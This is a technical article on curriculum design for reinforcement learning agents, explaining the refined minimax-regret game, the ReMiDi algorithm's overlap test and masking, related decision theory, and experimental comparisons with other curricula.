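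$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim\Lambda_1}\big[U_\theta(\tilde\pi)-U_\theta(\pi')\big]=\gamma^t\,\Pr(\tau\mid\pi',\Lambda_1)\,\big(V_\tau(\tilde\pi)-V_\tau(\pi')\big)$$

where $t$ is the step at which $\tau$ ends. The two policies earn the same in every run that does not pass through $\tau$, and Bayes' rule weights the levels in exactly the proportions in which they lead there. If $\tilde\pi$ did better from $\tau$ onwards, the right-hand side would be positive, and $\tilde\pi$ would have a higher average return under $\Lambda_1$. But $\pi'$ is a best reply to $\Lambda_1$, so no such rival exists. The comparison can use return instead of regret because, as Abdel Sadek and colleagues show, the two differ only by a constant once the distribution of levels is fixed.

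### Trajectories reached later or never

For a trajectory that first becomes reachable in round $i$, the prior is now $\Lambda_i$, because no earlier adversary's levels could have led the policy there. A trajectory that has left the realisable set never returns to it, so the agent was free to choose its behaviour from that point on. By the same calculation as before, if better behaviour existed under the Bayesian belief, the agent would have adopted it in round $i$.

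These changing priors are consistent with one another. Suppose the adversary plays $\Lambda_1$ nearly always, $\Lambda_2$ with a small probability $\varepsilon$, $\Lambda_3$ with probability $\varepsilon^2$, and so on. At a trajectory first reached in round $i$, the earlier distributions contribute nothing to Bayes' rule, and the later ones contribute less and less as $\varepsilon$ shrinks, so the belief converges to the one derived from $\Lambda_i$. Beliefs on realisable trajectories therefore have the form that sequential equilibrium requires.

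The remaining trajectories occur only if the agent does something that its policy never does. For example, a policy that always turns left may behave absurdly after a right turn, because no round rewarded it for doing better there. Beukman and colleagues' proof replaces such behaviour with a continuation that no alternative beats on every level still possible. By a standard result, such a continuation is optimal under at least one belief about those levels. The replacement doesn't change the policy's regret, because the policy never reaches these trajectories. The theorem therefore covers only realisable trajectories, and it guarantees nothing about how a BLP policy behaves after something outside the policy forces an action the policy never takes.

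Perfect Bayesian behaviour is also a weak property by itself. In the T-mazes, the belief at the junction is split evenly between left and right, so turning left, turning right and flipping a coin all have an expected return of zero. A policy that always turns left therefore satisfies the definition, although its regret in the right T-maze is 2.0. The worst-case guarantee comes from part (a) of the refinement theorem.

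### Why not minimise regret afresh at every step?

A more direct scheme would dispense with the rounds and apply minimax regret at each trajectory separately. Beukman and colleagues rejected two versions of it. In one, regret still counts from the start of the level, and the policy must minimise its worst case over $\Theta_\tau$, the levels that remain possible after $\tau$, for every $\tau$ at once:

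$$\pi\in\bigcap_{\tau}\ \arg\min_{\pi'}\ \max_{\theta\in\Theta_\tau}\text{Regret}_\theta(\pi')$$

This set can be empty. Consider again the two levels that require different first actions but look the same until after that action. Suppose a wrong first action lowers the return by the same amount in both, and let $q$ be the probability of the action that suits the first level. At the opening observation both levels are possible, so $q$ must be $\tfrac12$. After the second observation, $q$ must be $1$ in the first level and $0$ in the second, so no policy meets all three requirements.

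The other version counts regret only from the current trajectory onwards. A suitable policy then exists, but it can lose the overall guarantee. This happens in the $100 bet, where the agent lands in the room that matches its level 99% of the time. Each deterministic policy has the following regret.

| Bet in room $a$ | Bet in room $b$ | Regret on level A | Regret on level B |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0 | 200 |
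| A | B | 2 | 2 |
| B | A | 198 | 198 |
| B | B | 200 | 0 |

The best plan for the whole game is to follow the room, as in the second row. An agent that recalculates in each room flips a coin in both. This is equivalent to playing each of the four policies a quarter of the time, so its regret is 100 on either level.

The bet also shows what Bayes' rule adds to the theorem about beliefs. If the adversary plays A and B equally often, an agent in room $a$ should be 99% sure of level A, so it should bet on A. The adversary has other equilibrium strategies, because "follow the room" remains a best reply whenever the adversary plays level A between 1% and 99% of the time. Across that range, the agent's belief in level A when it is in room $a$ is at least 50%. If the agent could instead hold an arbitrary belief, say 90% on B, its best bet in room $a$ would be B, and it would return to a policy that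 risks far more than 2.

### The same problem in decision theory

Economists call this dynamic inconsistency, which means that a plan that is best at the outset is no longer best, by the same rule, when the time comes to carry it out. Hayashi (2008), in *Context dependence and consistency in dynamic choice under uncertainty*, traces it to two sources, new information and a change in the available options. The inconsistency in the bet comes only from new information, because the opening move involves no choice and so removes no options.

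*Minimizing Regret in Dynamic Decision Problems* (Halpern and Leung, 2015) gives an example of the other source. A student has an exam in two days and does not know whether it will be hard. She can study on both days, play today and study tomorrow, or play on both. The payoffs below are one set that satisfies the paper's conditions.

| Plan | Payoff if hard | Payoff if easy | Worst regret, all three plans compared | Worst regret on day two, last two plans compared |
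|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study, study | 11 | 0 | 8 | – |
| Play, study | 4 | 4 | 7 | 4 |
| Play, play | 2 | 8 | 9 | 2 |

On the first day, playing and then studying has the lowest worst-case regret, so she plays. On the second day she can no longer study on both days, and if she drops that plan from the comparison, playing again looks better than studying. Her preference changes only because she is comparing against different plans, since she has learned nothing new about the exam.

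Halpern and Leung address this by keeping forgone options in the comparison. The student's regret is then still 7 for studying and 9 for playing, so she studies. They prove that this prevents reversals whenever no information arrives. If the standard of comparison is fixed, the best plan in a large set is still the best in any smaller set that contains it. The standard is also fixed in the refined game, because regret is always measured against the best policy for the whole level, whatever the agent has already done.

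A fixed standard does not help with the $100 bet, where no option disappears. Hayashi considers an agent that has a set of possible priors and minimises its highest expected regret over them, updating each prior by Bayes' rule when information arrives. The agent's choices stay consistent exactly when the set is "rectangular", which roughly means that it contains every combination of one prior's probabilities for the news with other priors' posteriors after each piece of news.

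The condition is demanding. In the bet, a prior that is certain of level B stays certain of it in room $a$, and a prior that is certain of level A stays certain of it in room $b$. A rectangular set must therefore include a prior under which each room always indicates the wrong level. Under that prior, following the room always loses, and the best worst case is a coin flip with a regret of 100. The agent is now consistent, but only because it is as pessimistic at the start as it would have been later. Halpern and Leung, who extend the condition to weighted priors, observe that it often fails in practice.

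Hayashi also considers "sophisticated" agents, which accept the inconsistency and plan around it by predicting their later choices and working backwards. The student would realise that if she plays today, she will not study tomorrow. She would therefore compare only studying on both days with playing on both, and start studying today. Her worst regret would be 8, although 7 was possible. Foresight doesn't help with the bet, because there is no earlier choice to adjust.

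Schlag and Zapechelnyuk build this kind of planning into an equilibrium concept. In a perfect compromise equilibrium, each player has a set of priors and updates each one separately. In every situation, she minimises her largest loss across the resulting beliefs, treating her choices in other situations as fixed. An equilibrium always exists in finite games, and with a single prior it is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium. However, the concept gives up the guarantee from the start of the game. If the bettor has two priors, one certain of A and one certain of B, her best compromise in either room is the coin flip.

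A further proposal comes much closer. Halpern and Leung (2012), in *Weighted Sets of Probabilities and Minimax Weighted Expected Regret*, attach a weight to each prior and multiply expected regret by it. In their updating rule, a prior loses weight when it explains the evidence poorly. In room $a$, the prior for level B keeps only 1/99 of the weight of the prior for level A. If $p$ is the probability of betting on A, the agent sets the two weighted regrets equal:

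$$200(1-p)=\tfrac{1}{99}\cdot 200p\;\Rightarrow\;p=0.99$$

It bets with the room 99% of the time and against it 1% of the time. Over the whole game, it picks the wrong level in 1.98% of runs, which gives a regret of 3.96. That is far below 100 but still about twice the original plan's regret.

Hayashi proves that if an agent considers only the options still open to it and must be consistent as its information and options change, it can use worst-case reasoning only in the first period. After that, it has to maximise expected payoff under a single prior, updated by Bayes' rule. A BLP policy has a similar structure on the trajectories it can realise. Worst-case reasoning determines the distributions $\Lambda_1,\Lambda_2,\dots$ and the policy's replies to them, and during a run the agent acts as a Bayesian whose prior is one of those distributions.

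## Turning the game into a training algorithm

To train a BLP policy, one has to find or approximate the equilibrium of each refined game. Beukman and colleagues propose an algorithm for this called ReMiDi (Refining Minimax Regret Distributions). The exact form yields a BLP policy if every round converges. For their larger experiments, they used a version that needs less compute and differs from the exact one in several ways.

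### The exact algorithm

ReMiDi keeps a list of finished policies and a list of finished adversaries, both empty at the start. Each pass through the outer loop is one round:

1. Create a new adversary $\Lambda_i$ and a new policy $\pi_i$.
2. Draw a level from $\Lambda_i$.
3. Merge $\pi_i$ with the finished policies into a single acting policy, using a rule named Combine.
4. Play the level with the merged policy and record the trajectory.
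5. If the trajectory is realisable on the levels of earlier adversaries, skip the update. Otherwise, update both $\pi_i$ and $\Lambda_i$.
6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 until $\pi_i$ and $\Lambda_i$ are in equilibrium, then add them to the lists.

The outer loop ends when every level has been in the support of some adversary, and the algorithm then returns the merged policy. The first round has no earlier adversaries, so step 5 skips nothing.

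Combine puts the constraint of the refined game into practice. With $\pi'_1=\pi_1$, the merged policy after $n$ rounds is

$$\pi'_n(a\mid\tau)=\begin{cases}\pi'_{n-1}(a\mid\tau) & \text{if } \tau\in\mathcal{T}_{\pi'_{n-1}}\Big(\bigcup_{j=1}^{n-1}\text{Supp}(\Lambda_j)\Big)\\ \pi_n(a\mid\tau) & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Combine uses the policy from the earliest round whose levels could have produced the trajectory. If no finished round qualifies, it uses the newest policy. In the six-level game with $\theta_7$ added, the first policy acts on $z$ and the third acts on $x$ and $y$. During an episode, Combine can switch only from an older policy to a newer one, because a trajectory that has left a round's realisable set never returns to it.

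Step 5 applies to the adversary as well as the agent, so the adversary gains nothing from a level that plays exactly like a covered one. The refined game would allow such levels, but skipping them does no harm and can save a lot of time. In the earlier example of 102 levels that all show $z$, skipping them leaves nothing to train after the first of the 101 rounds. The outer loop's stopping rule must then count skipped levels as covered. If the loop instead waited for every level to enter some adversary's support, it would never end, because skipped levels never enter one.

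### The version for larger environments

Beukman and colleagues built the practical version on PLR⊥, which trains the agent only on a buffer of high-regret levels. They run PLR⊥ as usual for a fixed time, and the resulting buffer serves as the first adversary. They then run PLR⊥ again with a second, empty buffer, and so on.

The algorithm would also work with a neural network that designs levels, as in PAIRED, but a buffer's support is easier to identify. A designer network normally gives every possible level at least a tiny probability, so its support is, strictly speaking, the whole family, and nothing would remain for a second round. A buffer is a finite list, so its support is the levels in it. But the list is only a sample, so the constraint does not protect the agent's behaviour on high-regret levels that resemble none of the stored ones.

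To decide whether a trajectory is realisable, the program repeats the agent's actions on every level in the earlier buffers and compares the observations. One can picture this as a shrinking set of suspects. Let $C_0$ be the stored levels that open with the same observation as the new one. After each action, any level whose next observation differs drops out:

$$C_{t+1}=\{\theta\in C_t : o^{\theta}_{t+1}=o_{t+1}\}$$

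Here $o_{t+1}$ is what the agent sees on the new level, and $o^\theta_{t+1}$ is what it would have seen on the stored level $\theta$ after the same actions. The trajectory is realisable as long as $C_t$ contains at least one level.

The program rejects a new level if some stored level matches to the end of the trajectory. A level with partial or no overlap can enter the current buffer if its regret is high enough.

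The program also uses the comparison to decide which steps the agent learns from. Beukman and colleagues do not store a separate policy for each round. They train a single network throughout and ignore the steps at which a stored level still matches. In its simplest form, the update to the network's weights then follows the direction

$$\sum_t m_t\,\hat{A}_t\,\nabla\log\pi(a_t\mid\tau_t),\qquad m_t=\begin{cases}0 & \text{if } C_t\neq\emptyset\\ 1 & \text{if } C_t=\emptyset\end{cases}$$

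where $\hat{A}_t$ estimates how much better the action turned out than the policy's average. The factor $m_t$ is called a mask. The algorithm that they use for the updates, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), adds a clip that limits how far the action probabilities can move at once.

The maze experiments used four buffers of 256 levels and allowed 1,000 replays for each, where a replay is one training update on levels from the buffer. After the first three buffers have used their replays, training stays on the fourth for the rest of the 30,000-update run, so the fourth adversary accounts for roughly nine-tenths of the run. The experiments scored levels by true regret, which is available in a maze because a shortest-path search gives the best possible return.

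### One episode through the overlap test

In the T-mazes built for this experiment, the episode ends as soon as the agent moves. The agent sees only a window of 5 × 5 squares. Suppose the first buffer has filled with 256 T-mazes and the second round has begun. The generator then produces an ordinary maze with the same opening view as a T-maze. The agent turns left on the spot, steps forward and walks on.

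| Step | In the new maze, the agent sees | In the stored T-mazes, after the same actions | Stored levels that still match | Mask $m_t$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | a junction | the same junction | 256 | 0 |
| 1 | the opening on the left | the same opening | 256 | 0 |
| 2 | a bend in the passage | the episode has ended | none | 1 |
| 3 onwards | the rest of the maze | – | none | 1 |

The overlap is partial, so the maze can enter the second buffer. When the agent trains on it and takes the same path, only the choices from step 2 onward affect the update, even if an earlier left turn led to the goal. If the generator had produced another T-maze, all 256 levels, or at least those with the same views, would have matched it to the end, and the program would have rejected the new maze. The T-mazes' random borders do not affect this comparison.

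The test result depends on what the agent does during the test. For example, a level's left arm might end like a T-maze while its right arm opens into a large maze. If the agent goes only left during the test, the overlap is complete and the program rejects the level, even though the agent could have learned something on the right.

Partial overlap can cause the opposite problem. The test admits the earlier maze with a passage on the left and a closed room on the right, where the frozen coin flip leaves a regret of 0.45 no matter how well the agent learns the passage. That regret can keep the maze in the buffer after the agent has nothing more to learn from it.

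### What the comparison costs

By the fourth round, the three earlier buffers hold 768 levels in total, so each step on a new level can require up to 768 additional simulated steps. The agent plays in 32 copies of the environment at once, for 256 steps each, so a batch has 8,192 steps and the comparison can add up to 6.3 million more. These simulated steps take less computation than ordinary training steps, because the actions are already known and the network does not have to choose them, and they can run in parallel. Still, the total computation grows with the size and number of the buffers. Beukman and colleagues also tried buffers of 1,000 levels, and found that buffers of 256 performed better and required less computation.

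The comparison also requires deterministic levels. If the same actions on the same level can produce different observations, a mismatch no longer rules out the stored level. Beukman and colleagues suggest two workarounds but needed neither for their own environments.

The first is to make the random seed part of the level, so that each level has only one possible outcome for any sequence of actions. This restores the exact test but multiplies the number of levels. If a level contains 20 independent coin flips that the agent can see, it becomes about a million levels, and a buffer of 256 can hold very few of them. Most of the original level's possible trajectories would then look new, and the mask would let the agent change its behaviour on them.

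Fixed seeds also change what regret means. If the agent must bet on a fair coin in some level, no policy can do better than break even, so the regret is zero. Once the seed is part of the level, the comparison policy always wins the bet, and the agent has regret that it cannot remove. Levels of this kind cause the stall in the first place.

The second suggestion is a belief model, which would learn the probability $P(\tau\mid\Lambda_i)$ that each earlier adversary's levels produce a given trajectory. If this probability is below a threshold for every earlier adversary, the program treats the trajectory as new. But covered levels can also produce rare trajectories, so a high threshold would release behaviour that should stay frozen, while a low one would freeze behaviour that could safely improve. Long trajectories are also a problem because each one is improbable, even when nothing unusual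 has happened. For example, any particular sequence of 20 fair coin flips has a probability of about one in a million.

Beukman and colleagues cite existing work on belief models, including Jiang, Dennis and colleagues (2022). That paper, *Grounding Aleatoric Uncertainty for Unsupervised Environment Design*, uses a belief model for a different purpose. Its agent drives a car on tracks with invisible black ice, and an adversary that presents too much ice can teach the agent to drive as if ice were common. To prevent this, a second simulator copies the car's state at each step and resamples the ice according to its probability given the drive so far. The agent learns from what happens in this simulator.

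Such a model could also be used for the overlap test. A trajectory is realisable if the model assigns a probability above zero to any covered level after it. The driving experiment does not show how well a learned model would do this, because Jiang and colleagues calculated the exact probabilities from a known distribution of ice. They suggest that a model could learn these probabilities from recorded trajectories. A learned model rarely outputs an exact zero, so the overlap test would still need a threshold.

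### Rounds of fixed length

The exact algorithm ends a round when the policy and the adversary reach equilibrium, but it is hard to tell whether training has reached that point. Beukman and colleagues mention an approximate test, stopping when the agent's expected regret on the adversary's levels stops changing, but they chose the simpler method of running a fixed number of updates. Regret can also stay constant without equilibrium, as it does when the agent has not yet found any reward.

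If a round ends too early, exact freezing makes the remaining error permanent. For example, if the first round stops while the agent turns left at the junction with probability 0.6, its regret in the right T-maze stays at 1.2 instead of 1.0.

Ordinary mazes carry the same risk. If the second buffer contains mazes that the agent has not solved after 1,000 replays, those mazes still count as covered from the third round on. The mask then removes them from training, along with the opening steps of any other maze for as long as it looks the same as one of them. The algorithm therefore preserves the agent's failures on the covered mazes, even though the agent could have learned to solve them with more time.

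Fixing the number of rounds also limits coverage. Four adversaries with 256 levels each cannot cover a large family, so the final policy is not strictly a BLP policy. Even with perfect convergence, levels outside all four buffers have only the fourth round's guarantee, which bounds their worst regret.

### Stored policies or a single network

Keeping separate policies and using Combine would preserve the old behaviour exactly, whatever happens in later rounds. The layer sizes that Beukman and colleagues list for the maze agent imply fewer than a million weights, so storing four copies would take up only a few megabytes. Running them is harder because the network builds up a memory from the start of the episode. A newer policy can take over partway through only if it has followed the episode from the beginning or reads the whole trajectory so far at the switch.

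The switch is the greater burden, because the agent needs it after training as well as during it. At every step, the switch has to check whether the trajectory could have come from a covered level. In the mazes, this requires access to the stored levels and a simulator while the agent acts. A robot outside the laboratory would need a simulator that reproduces its observations exactly, or a good belief model. Each round's new policy may also have to relearn basic skills, such as walking around a wall, unless it starts as a copy of the previous one.

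Masking avoids all of this. Training still requires the comparison with stored levels, but the finished agent is one ordinary network that keeps the skills it learned in earlier rounds. However, masking loses the guarantee, because even though the mask leaves covered steps out of the update, the update changes weights that the network also uses on those steps. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) gives an idea of how large the effect could be. In a typical run of DQN, an algorithm that picks the action with the highest estimated value, a single update on an Atari game changed the preferred action in about 10% of all states.

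PPO does not rule this out. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect of Value and Policy Churn* (Tang and Berseth, 2024) points out that PPO's clip applies only to the situations in the current batch, and the policy can move further elsewhere. Tang and Berseth reduce the effect by penalising changes on a second batch. But their penalty compares the network with its version from one update earlier, so small changes can still add up over thousands of updates.

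Sharing weights helps with the unsolved mazes in the second buffer, because an agent that improves on other mazes in the third and fourth rounds will probably improve on these too. Exact freezing would prevent that. At the T-maze junction, however, later training could disrupt the coin flip through the same shared weights. Beukman and colleagues could have occasionally retrained the agent on levels from earlier buffers, but they chose the simpler method. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (Liu and Chen, 2026) uses similar retraining in a curriculum without a constrained game, where the agent revisits early levels and retrains on those where its return is below a set threshold.

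## What the experiments show, and how other curricula deal with the stall

Beukman and colleagues tested ReMiDi in two tabular games, two maze tasks, a guessing game and a robot simulator. Every task except one control contains irreducible regret by design. They ran the tabular games with 50 random seeds and the other tasks with 10. The adversaries scored levels by true regret or, in the robot simulator, by a close substitute.

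Outside the tabular games, Beukman and colleagues compared ReMiDi with PLR⊥ using the same regret score, and with a version of PLR⊥ that fills its buffer with the levels where the agent's return is lowest. The second baseline stands in for methods that train for the worst-case return. They tuned the learning settings for PLR⊥ and reused them for ReMiDi, so the tuning is unlikely to have favoured ReMiDi.

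### The tabular games

The control experiment uses the six levels from the earlier worked example but gives each level its own observation, so the agent can tell which level it is in and one policy can be optimal on all of them. Ordinary minimax regret training brought regret to zero on all six levels, so there was nothing to refine.

In the second game, two levels share each observation, as in the worked example. Ordinary training soon reached the minimax value, and its adversary ended up sampling only $\theta_5$ and $\theta_6$. Regret on the other two observations stayed higher than necessary. ReMiDi's first adversary also ended up sampling only those two levels, but its second sampled the remaining four, and the policy reached the lowest achievable worst-case regret on every observation.

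Beukman and colleagues concede that a slower adversary, or one with a stronger incentive to spread its choices, would have helped the ordinary method. The method would still have used many of its samples on levels from which the policy had nothing left to learn. The game is also an easy test of retention, because the policy is a table with a separate entry for each observation, so training on $x$ cannot change the coin flip on $z$.

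### Mazes with junctions, and mazes with blindfolds

In the first maze experiment, the generator produces a T-maze half the time and an ordinary maze with 25 randomly placed walls the other half. PLR⊥ trained almost entirely on T-mazes and did poorly on a standard set of unseen test mazes. ReMiDi trained on T-mazes at first but later stopped, and it solved more of the test mazes than either of the other two methods.

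The second experiment replaces the T-mazes with blindfolds. Half of the generated mazes have a blindfold, which sets everything the agent observes to zero. The best policy for a particular maze can follow a fixed route without seeing, but a blindfolded agent can't tell which maze it is in and has to search for a route, so much of its regret is irreducible. PLR⊥ again trained almost entirely on the blindfolded levels. ReMiDi again did better on the test mazes, but PLR⊥ still solved many of them. Beukman and colleagues cite earlier work which found that blind navigation agents build maps in their memories. An agent can therefore still learn skills on levels with irreducible regret that carry over to other levels, and the damage from a stall depends on how much it learns there.

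### Sixty-four levers

The lever game lasts one step. The agent pulls one of 64 levers, only one of which is correct. On half of the levels, the agent sees which lever is correct, and the reward is +1 for pulling it and −1 for pulling any other. On the other half, the correct lever is hidden and the rewards are +10 and −10.

With a hidden answer, the agent can do no better in the worst case than pull a lever at random. Its regret is then

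$$10-\Big(\tfrac{1}{64}\cdot 10-\tfrac{63}{64}\cdot 10\Big)=10+9.69\approx 19.7$$

With a visible answer, regret is at most $1-(-1)=2$, even for an agent that always pulls a wrong lever, so the adversary has no reason to offer one. The tenfold payoff widens the gap, but the stall would also occur with equal payoffs. Guessing would then have a regret of 1.97 on both kinds of level, so an agent that ignored a visible answer and guessed would already have the lowest possible worst-case regret.

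The results matched this analysis. PLR⊥ trained almost only on levels with hidden answers and failed on levels with visible answers, which ReMiDi solved perfectly. When the answers were hidden, both methods solved about 1 level in 64.

### Four robots

For the last experiment, Beukman and colleagues used four simulated robots in Brax, a physics simulator: Ant, Half-Cheetah, Hopper and Walker. On type A levels, the robot should walk forward for 100 steps while the level disturbs it by rescaling its actions. On type B levels, it takes a single action, which earns +10,000 or −10,000 depending on the sign of one component. The agent can see which type of level it faces, but has no information about which sign is correct.

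A coin flip on type B has a regret of 10,000, while no method averaged a walking return above about 350. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the return for walking without disturbances, over 10 seeds.

| Robot | PLR⊥ | Lowest-return adversary | ReMiDi |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | −50 ± 2 | −49 ± 4 | 257 ± 35 |
| Half-Cheetah | −19 ± 14 | −16 ± 3 | 321 ± 16 |
| Hopper | 67 ± 19 | 86 ± 15 | 193 ± 2 |
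| Walker | 126 ± 68 | 148 ± 67 | 344 ± 21 |

The gaps are large compared with the spread between seeds. True regret is not available here, because nobody knows the optimal policy for each disturbance. Beukman and colleagues replaced the best return with the return of a policy trained to convergence without disturbances, reasoning that an agent that knew the disturbance could cancel it.

### Did the agent keep its old behaviour?

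The refined game is meant to improve the policy on new levels without any loss on covered ones. The experiments measure the improvement well, but Beukman and colleagues report results on covered levels only for the tabular and lever games. They do not say how often the maze agent turns left at the junction after the later rounds, or what the robots do on type B levels.

The lever result is weak evidence that both agents still satisfy minimax regret. Beukman and colleagues cite the solve rate of about 1/64 on hidden answers, but every policy has that solve rate if each lever is correct equally often. An agent that had forgotten how to guess at random and always pulled the first lever would also solve exactly one hidden level in 64, and its regret on each of the other 63 would be 20.

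The T-mazes have the same problem, since any policy solves half of an even mixture. Detecting forgetting would require recording the action probabilities at the junction, or the regret in each T-maze separately. This check matters because masking alone does not guarantee that the old behaviour survives.

Two more comparisons are missing. One is domain randomisation, the simplest curriculum. It would have given the agent an ordinary maze in half of its episodes and a visible lever in half of its pulls, which might well have been enough to learn both. The other is ReMiDi without the mask, which would separate the effect of changing the levels from that of protecting the old behaviour. I suspect the change of levels accounts for nearly all of the gain on test mazes, since the mask can only withhold training there.

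### Sampling by learnability

Several other curricula deal with the shortcomings of regret by changing how they choose levels, without freezing any of the agent's behaviour. The best known, Sampling for Learnability (SFL), which Rutherford and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces regret with learnability. If the agent solves a level with probability $p$, the level's learnability is $p(1-p)$, which is zero when the agent always fails or always succeeds and peaks at 0.25 when it succeeds half the time. SFL generates many random levels, estimates $p$ on each and trains the agent on those with the highest learnability.

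The rule is sensible where failure means that the agent still has something to learn, but failure at the T-maze junction doesn't mean that. The next table compares a T-maze with ordinary mazes at several stages of learning, again with a payoff of 0.9 for reaching the goal.

| Level | Solve rate $p$ | True regret | $p(1-p)$ | Standard deviation of return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either T-maze, with a coin flip | 0.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.0 |
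| Maze the agent never solves | 0 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
| Maze it solves one time in ten | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.27 |
| Maze it solves half the time | 0.5 | 0.45 | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Maze it always solves | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The coin flip gives both T-mazes the highest possible learnability, so this rule can favor the same useless levels as regret. Its one advantage is that a maze the agent solves half the time ties with a T-maze, whereas under regret it ranks far below. But an agent just beginning to solve mazes will still see mostly T-mazes.

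Selecting mazes by learnability also loses the protection that regret provides. Suppose the agent turns left with probability $q$. It solves the left T-maze with probability $q$ and the right one with probability $1-q$, so both have a learnability of $q(1-q)$. If $q$ drifts to 0.8, a regret adversary offers more right T-mazes, which pushes $q$ back toward 0.5. The learnability rule treats the two mazes alike, so it doesn't correct the drift. If the agent ends up always turning left, both scores fall to zero and the rule selects the ordinary mazes instead. This ends the stall but leaves a regret of 2.0 in the right T-maze.

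The rule works much better in the lever game. Environments with a hidden answer have $p=1/64$ and a learnability of about 0.015, as do those with a visible answer while the agent is still guessing. Once the agent begins to use the visible answers, the learnability of those environments rises towards 0.25 and they dominate training. Whether learnability avoids the stall therefore depends on how often the agent succeeds by chance in environments where it cannot improve.

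### An optimisation framework with a convergence proof

Monette, Letcher and colleagues (2025), in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design*, keep a list of levels and learn a probability for each. Their algorithm, NCC, solves

$$\min_x\max_y\;\sum_\theta y_\theta\,s_\theta(\pi_x)+\alpha\,\mathcal{H}(y)$$

where $x$ stands for the weights of the agent's network, $y_\theta$ is the probability of level $\theta$ and $s_\theta$ is its score. The entropy $\mathcal{H}(y)$ is larger when the probabilities are more even, and $\alpha$ sets how much this counts. Because of the entropy term, the adversary has a single best reply to each policy, which makes the problem far more tractable.

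If the score is regret or negative return, and the adversary learns much faster than the agent, a theorem guarantees that some policy during training comes arbitrarily close to a stationary point, where small changes to the weights no longer improve the objective. Earlier results applied only if training converged. A stationary point need not be the best policy overall, so the theorem does not guarantee the minimax value $W$. The proof also assumes a fixed list of levels and a simplified learning rule, and it does not cover learnability as the score.

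The entropy term reduces the stall but doesn't remove it. Without a minimum probability for each level, the adversary's best reply gives each level a probability proportional to $e^{s_\theta/\alpha}$. With $\alpha=0.032$, the setting that Monette and colleagues list for regret in mazes, an unsolved maze with a regret of 0.9 gets about 1/23 of a T-maze's probability. When the agent improves and that regret falls to 0.8, the fraction falls to about 1/500, so the agent gets less practice on the maze as it improves. The theorem requires a minimum probability for every level, which keeps some practice going, though possibly very little.

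For their experiments, they extended learnability to tasks without a clear success or failure. The new score multiplies the standard deviation of a level's returns by a factor that shrinks as the level's average return moves away from the average for the whole buffer. The last column of the table above gives the standard deviation, which is more than twice as high for a T-maze as it could be for any ordinary maze.

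Over 10 seeds, NCC with learnability clearly beat SFL, PLR and domain randomisation in XLand-Minigrid, a family of grid tasks. In Craftax, a survival game, it did about as well as SFL with the extended score, and both beat PLR. In ordinary mazes, NCC with true regret was well ahead of every other method when Monette and colleagues tested agents on the solvable levels where they did worst. So learnability is not always the better score, and regret did best on the kind of test it was designed for.

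### Novelty

A third approach gives the agent situations it has rarely met. Teoh, Li and Varakantham (2024), in *Improving Environment Novelty Quantification for Effective Unsupervised Environment Design*, cite regret stagnation as one reason for doing so. Their method, CENIE, keeps a window of recent states and actions and fits a statistical model to them, a mixture of bell curves. A level is novel if the model finds the agent's behaviour there improbable:

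$$\text{Novelty}_\theta=-\frac{1}{|X_\theta|}\sum_{x\in X_\theta}\log p(x)$$

where $X_\theta$ is the set of state-action pairs from the agent's run on the level. The probability of replaying a level is then a weighted average of one probability based on novelty and another based on regret.

This should help in the T-maze family. After a few thousand visits, the junction is familiar and ordinary mazes rank higher for novelty, so they get a share of the training however large the regret is elsewhere. The regret share keeps the agent training on the T-mazes too, which helps to maintain the coin flip. But novelty, like regret, doesn't measure what the agent can learn, since a level full of random patterns would stay novel indefinitely.

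Teoh and colleagues added CENIE to PLR⊥ and to ACCEL, which edits stored levels to make new ones instead of drawing them all at random. Across five seeds, PLR⊥ solved a very large maze of 51 × 51 squares in fewer than 10% of runs without CENIE and close to 50% with it. CENIE did not clearly improve ACCEL on that maze. In a two-legged walking task, CENIE raised the share of the state-action space that the agent visited from 43.4% to 55.3% for PLR⊥ and from 42.5% to 47.6% for ACCEL. These coverage figures are rough because they depend on a projection of the data to two dimensions.

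ACCEL alone mostly replayed easy and moderate walking levels, while ACCEL with CENIE moved on to harder ones. Teoh and colleagues suggest that irreducible regret on the easy levels could hold ACCEL back. They did not measure how much of the regret was irreducible, so the gain may instead come from more varied practice.

### Better estimates of regret

Two other methods still use regret but estimate it better. Mead and colleagues combine their score, Maximised Negative Advantage (MNA), with a generator named DEGen. PAIRED's generator builds the whole level before play begins and receives one reward at the end, so it is hard to tell which of its placements made the level difficult. DEGen builds squares only as they come into the agent's view, and receives a reward after each stretch of play.

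The experiments used ordinary mazes and mazes where the agent must fetch a key to open a door. The table gives the share of hand-designed test mazes the agent solved, averaged over 8 runs. The sizes refer to the training mazes.

| Method | Ordinary mazes | Key mazes, 13 × 13 | Key mazes, 21 × 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domain randomisation | 0.76 | 0.52 | – |
| SFL (learnability) | 0.88 | 0.68 | – |
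| PLR, maximum Monte Carlo | 0.83 | 0.29 | – |
| PLR, MNA | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.43 |
| ACCEL, MNA | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.31 |
| DEGen, MNA | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.80 |

On small mazes, most of the benefit comes from the new score, MNA, and DEGen's lead over the best replay method is within the margin of error. On large mazes, the generator matters more because random generation rarely produces a maze that needs the key. DEGen takes about four times as long to train as PLR. MNA is not always the better score, since maximum Monte Carlo beat it in both replay methods on the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban.

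DEGen also changes the game at a junction, because its generator fills in squares after the agent has moved. If the agent turns left, the generator can put the goal on the right, so choosing a direction at random doesn't protect the agent.

*TRACED* (Cho, Im and colleagues, 2025) estimates regret by adding a second term to positive value loss, the average error of a model trained to predict what happens next in the environment. The reasoning is that an agent that misjudges the consequences of its actions probably has something to learn. *TRACED* also estimates how much practice on one level reduces difficulty on others, which it calls co-learnability. A level's priority depends on the sum of its regret estimate and its weighted co-learnability.

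On 12 unseen mazes, TRACED did at least as well after 10,000 updates as its competitors did after 20,000. At 10,000 updates, its average solve rate was 22% higher than ACCEL's in relative terms, and it used 6% more computing time. Cho and colleagues chose to report results at 10,000 updates because, in long single-seed runs, both methods began to oscillate after converging.

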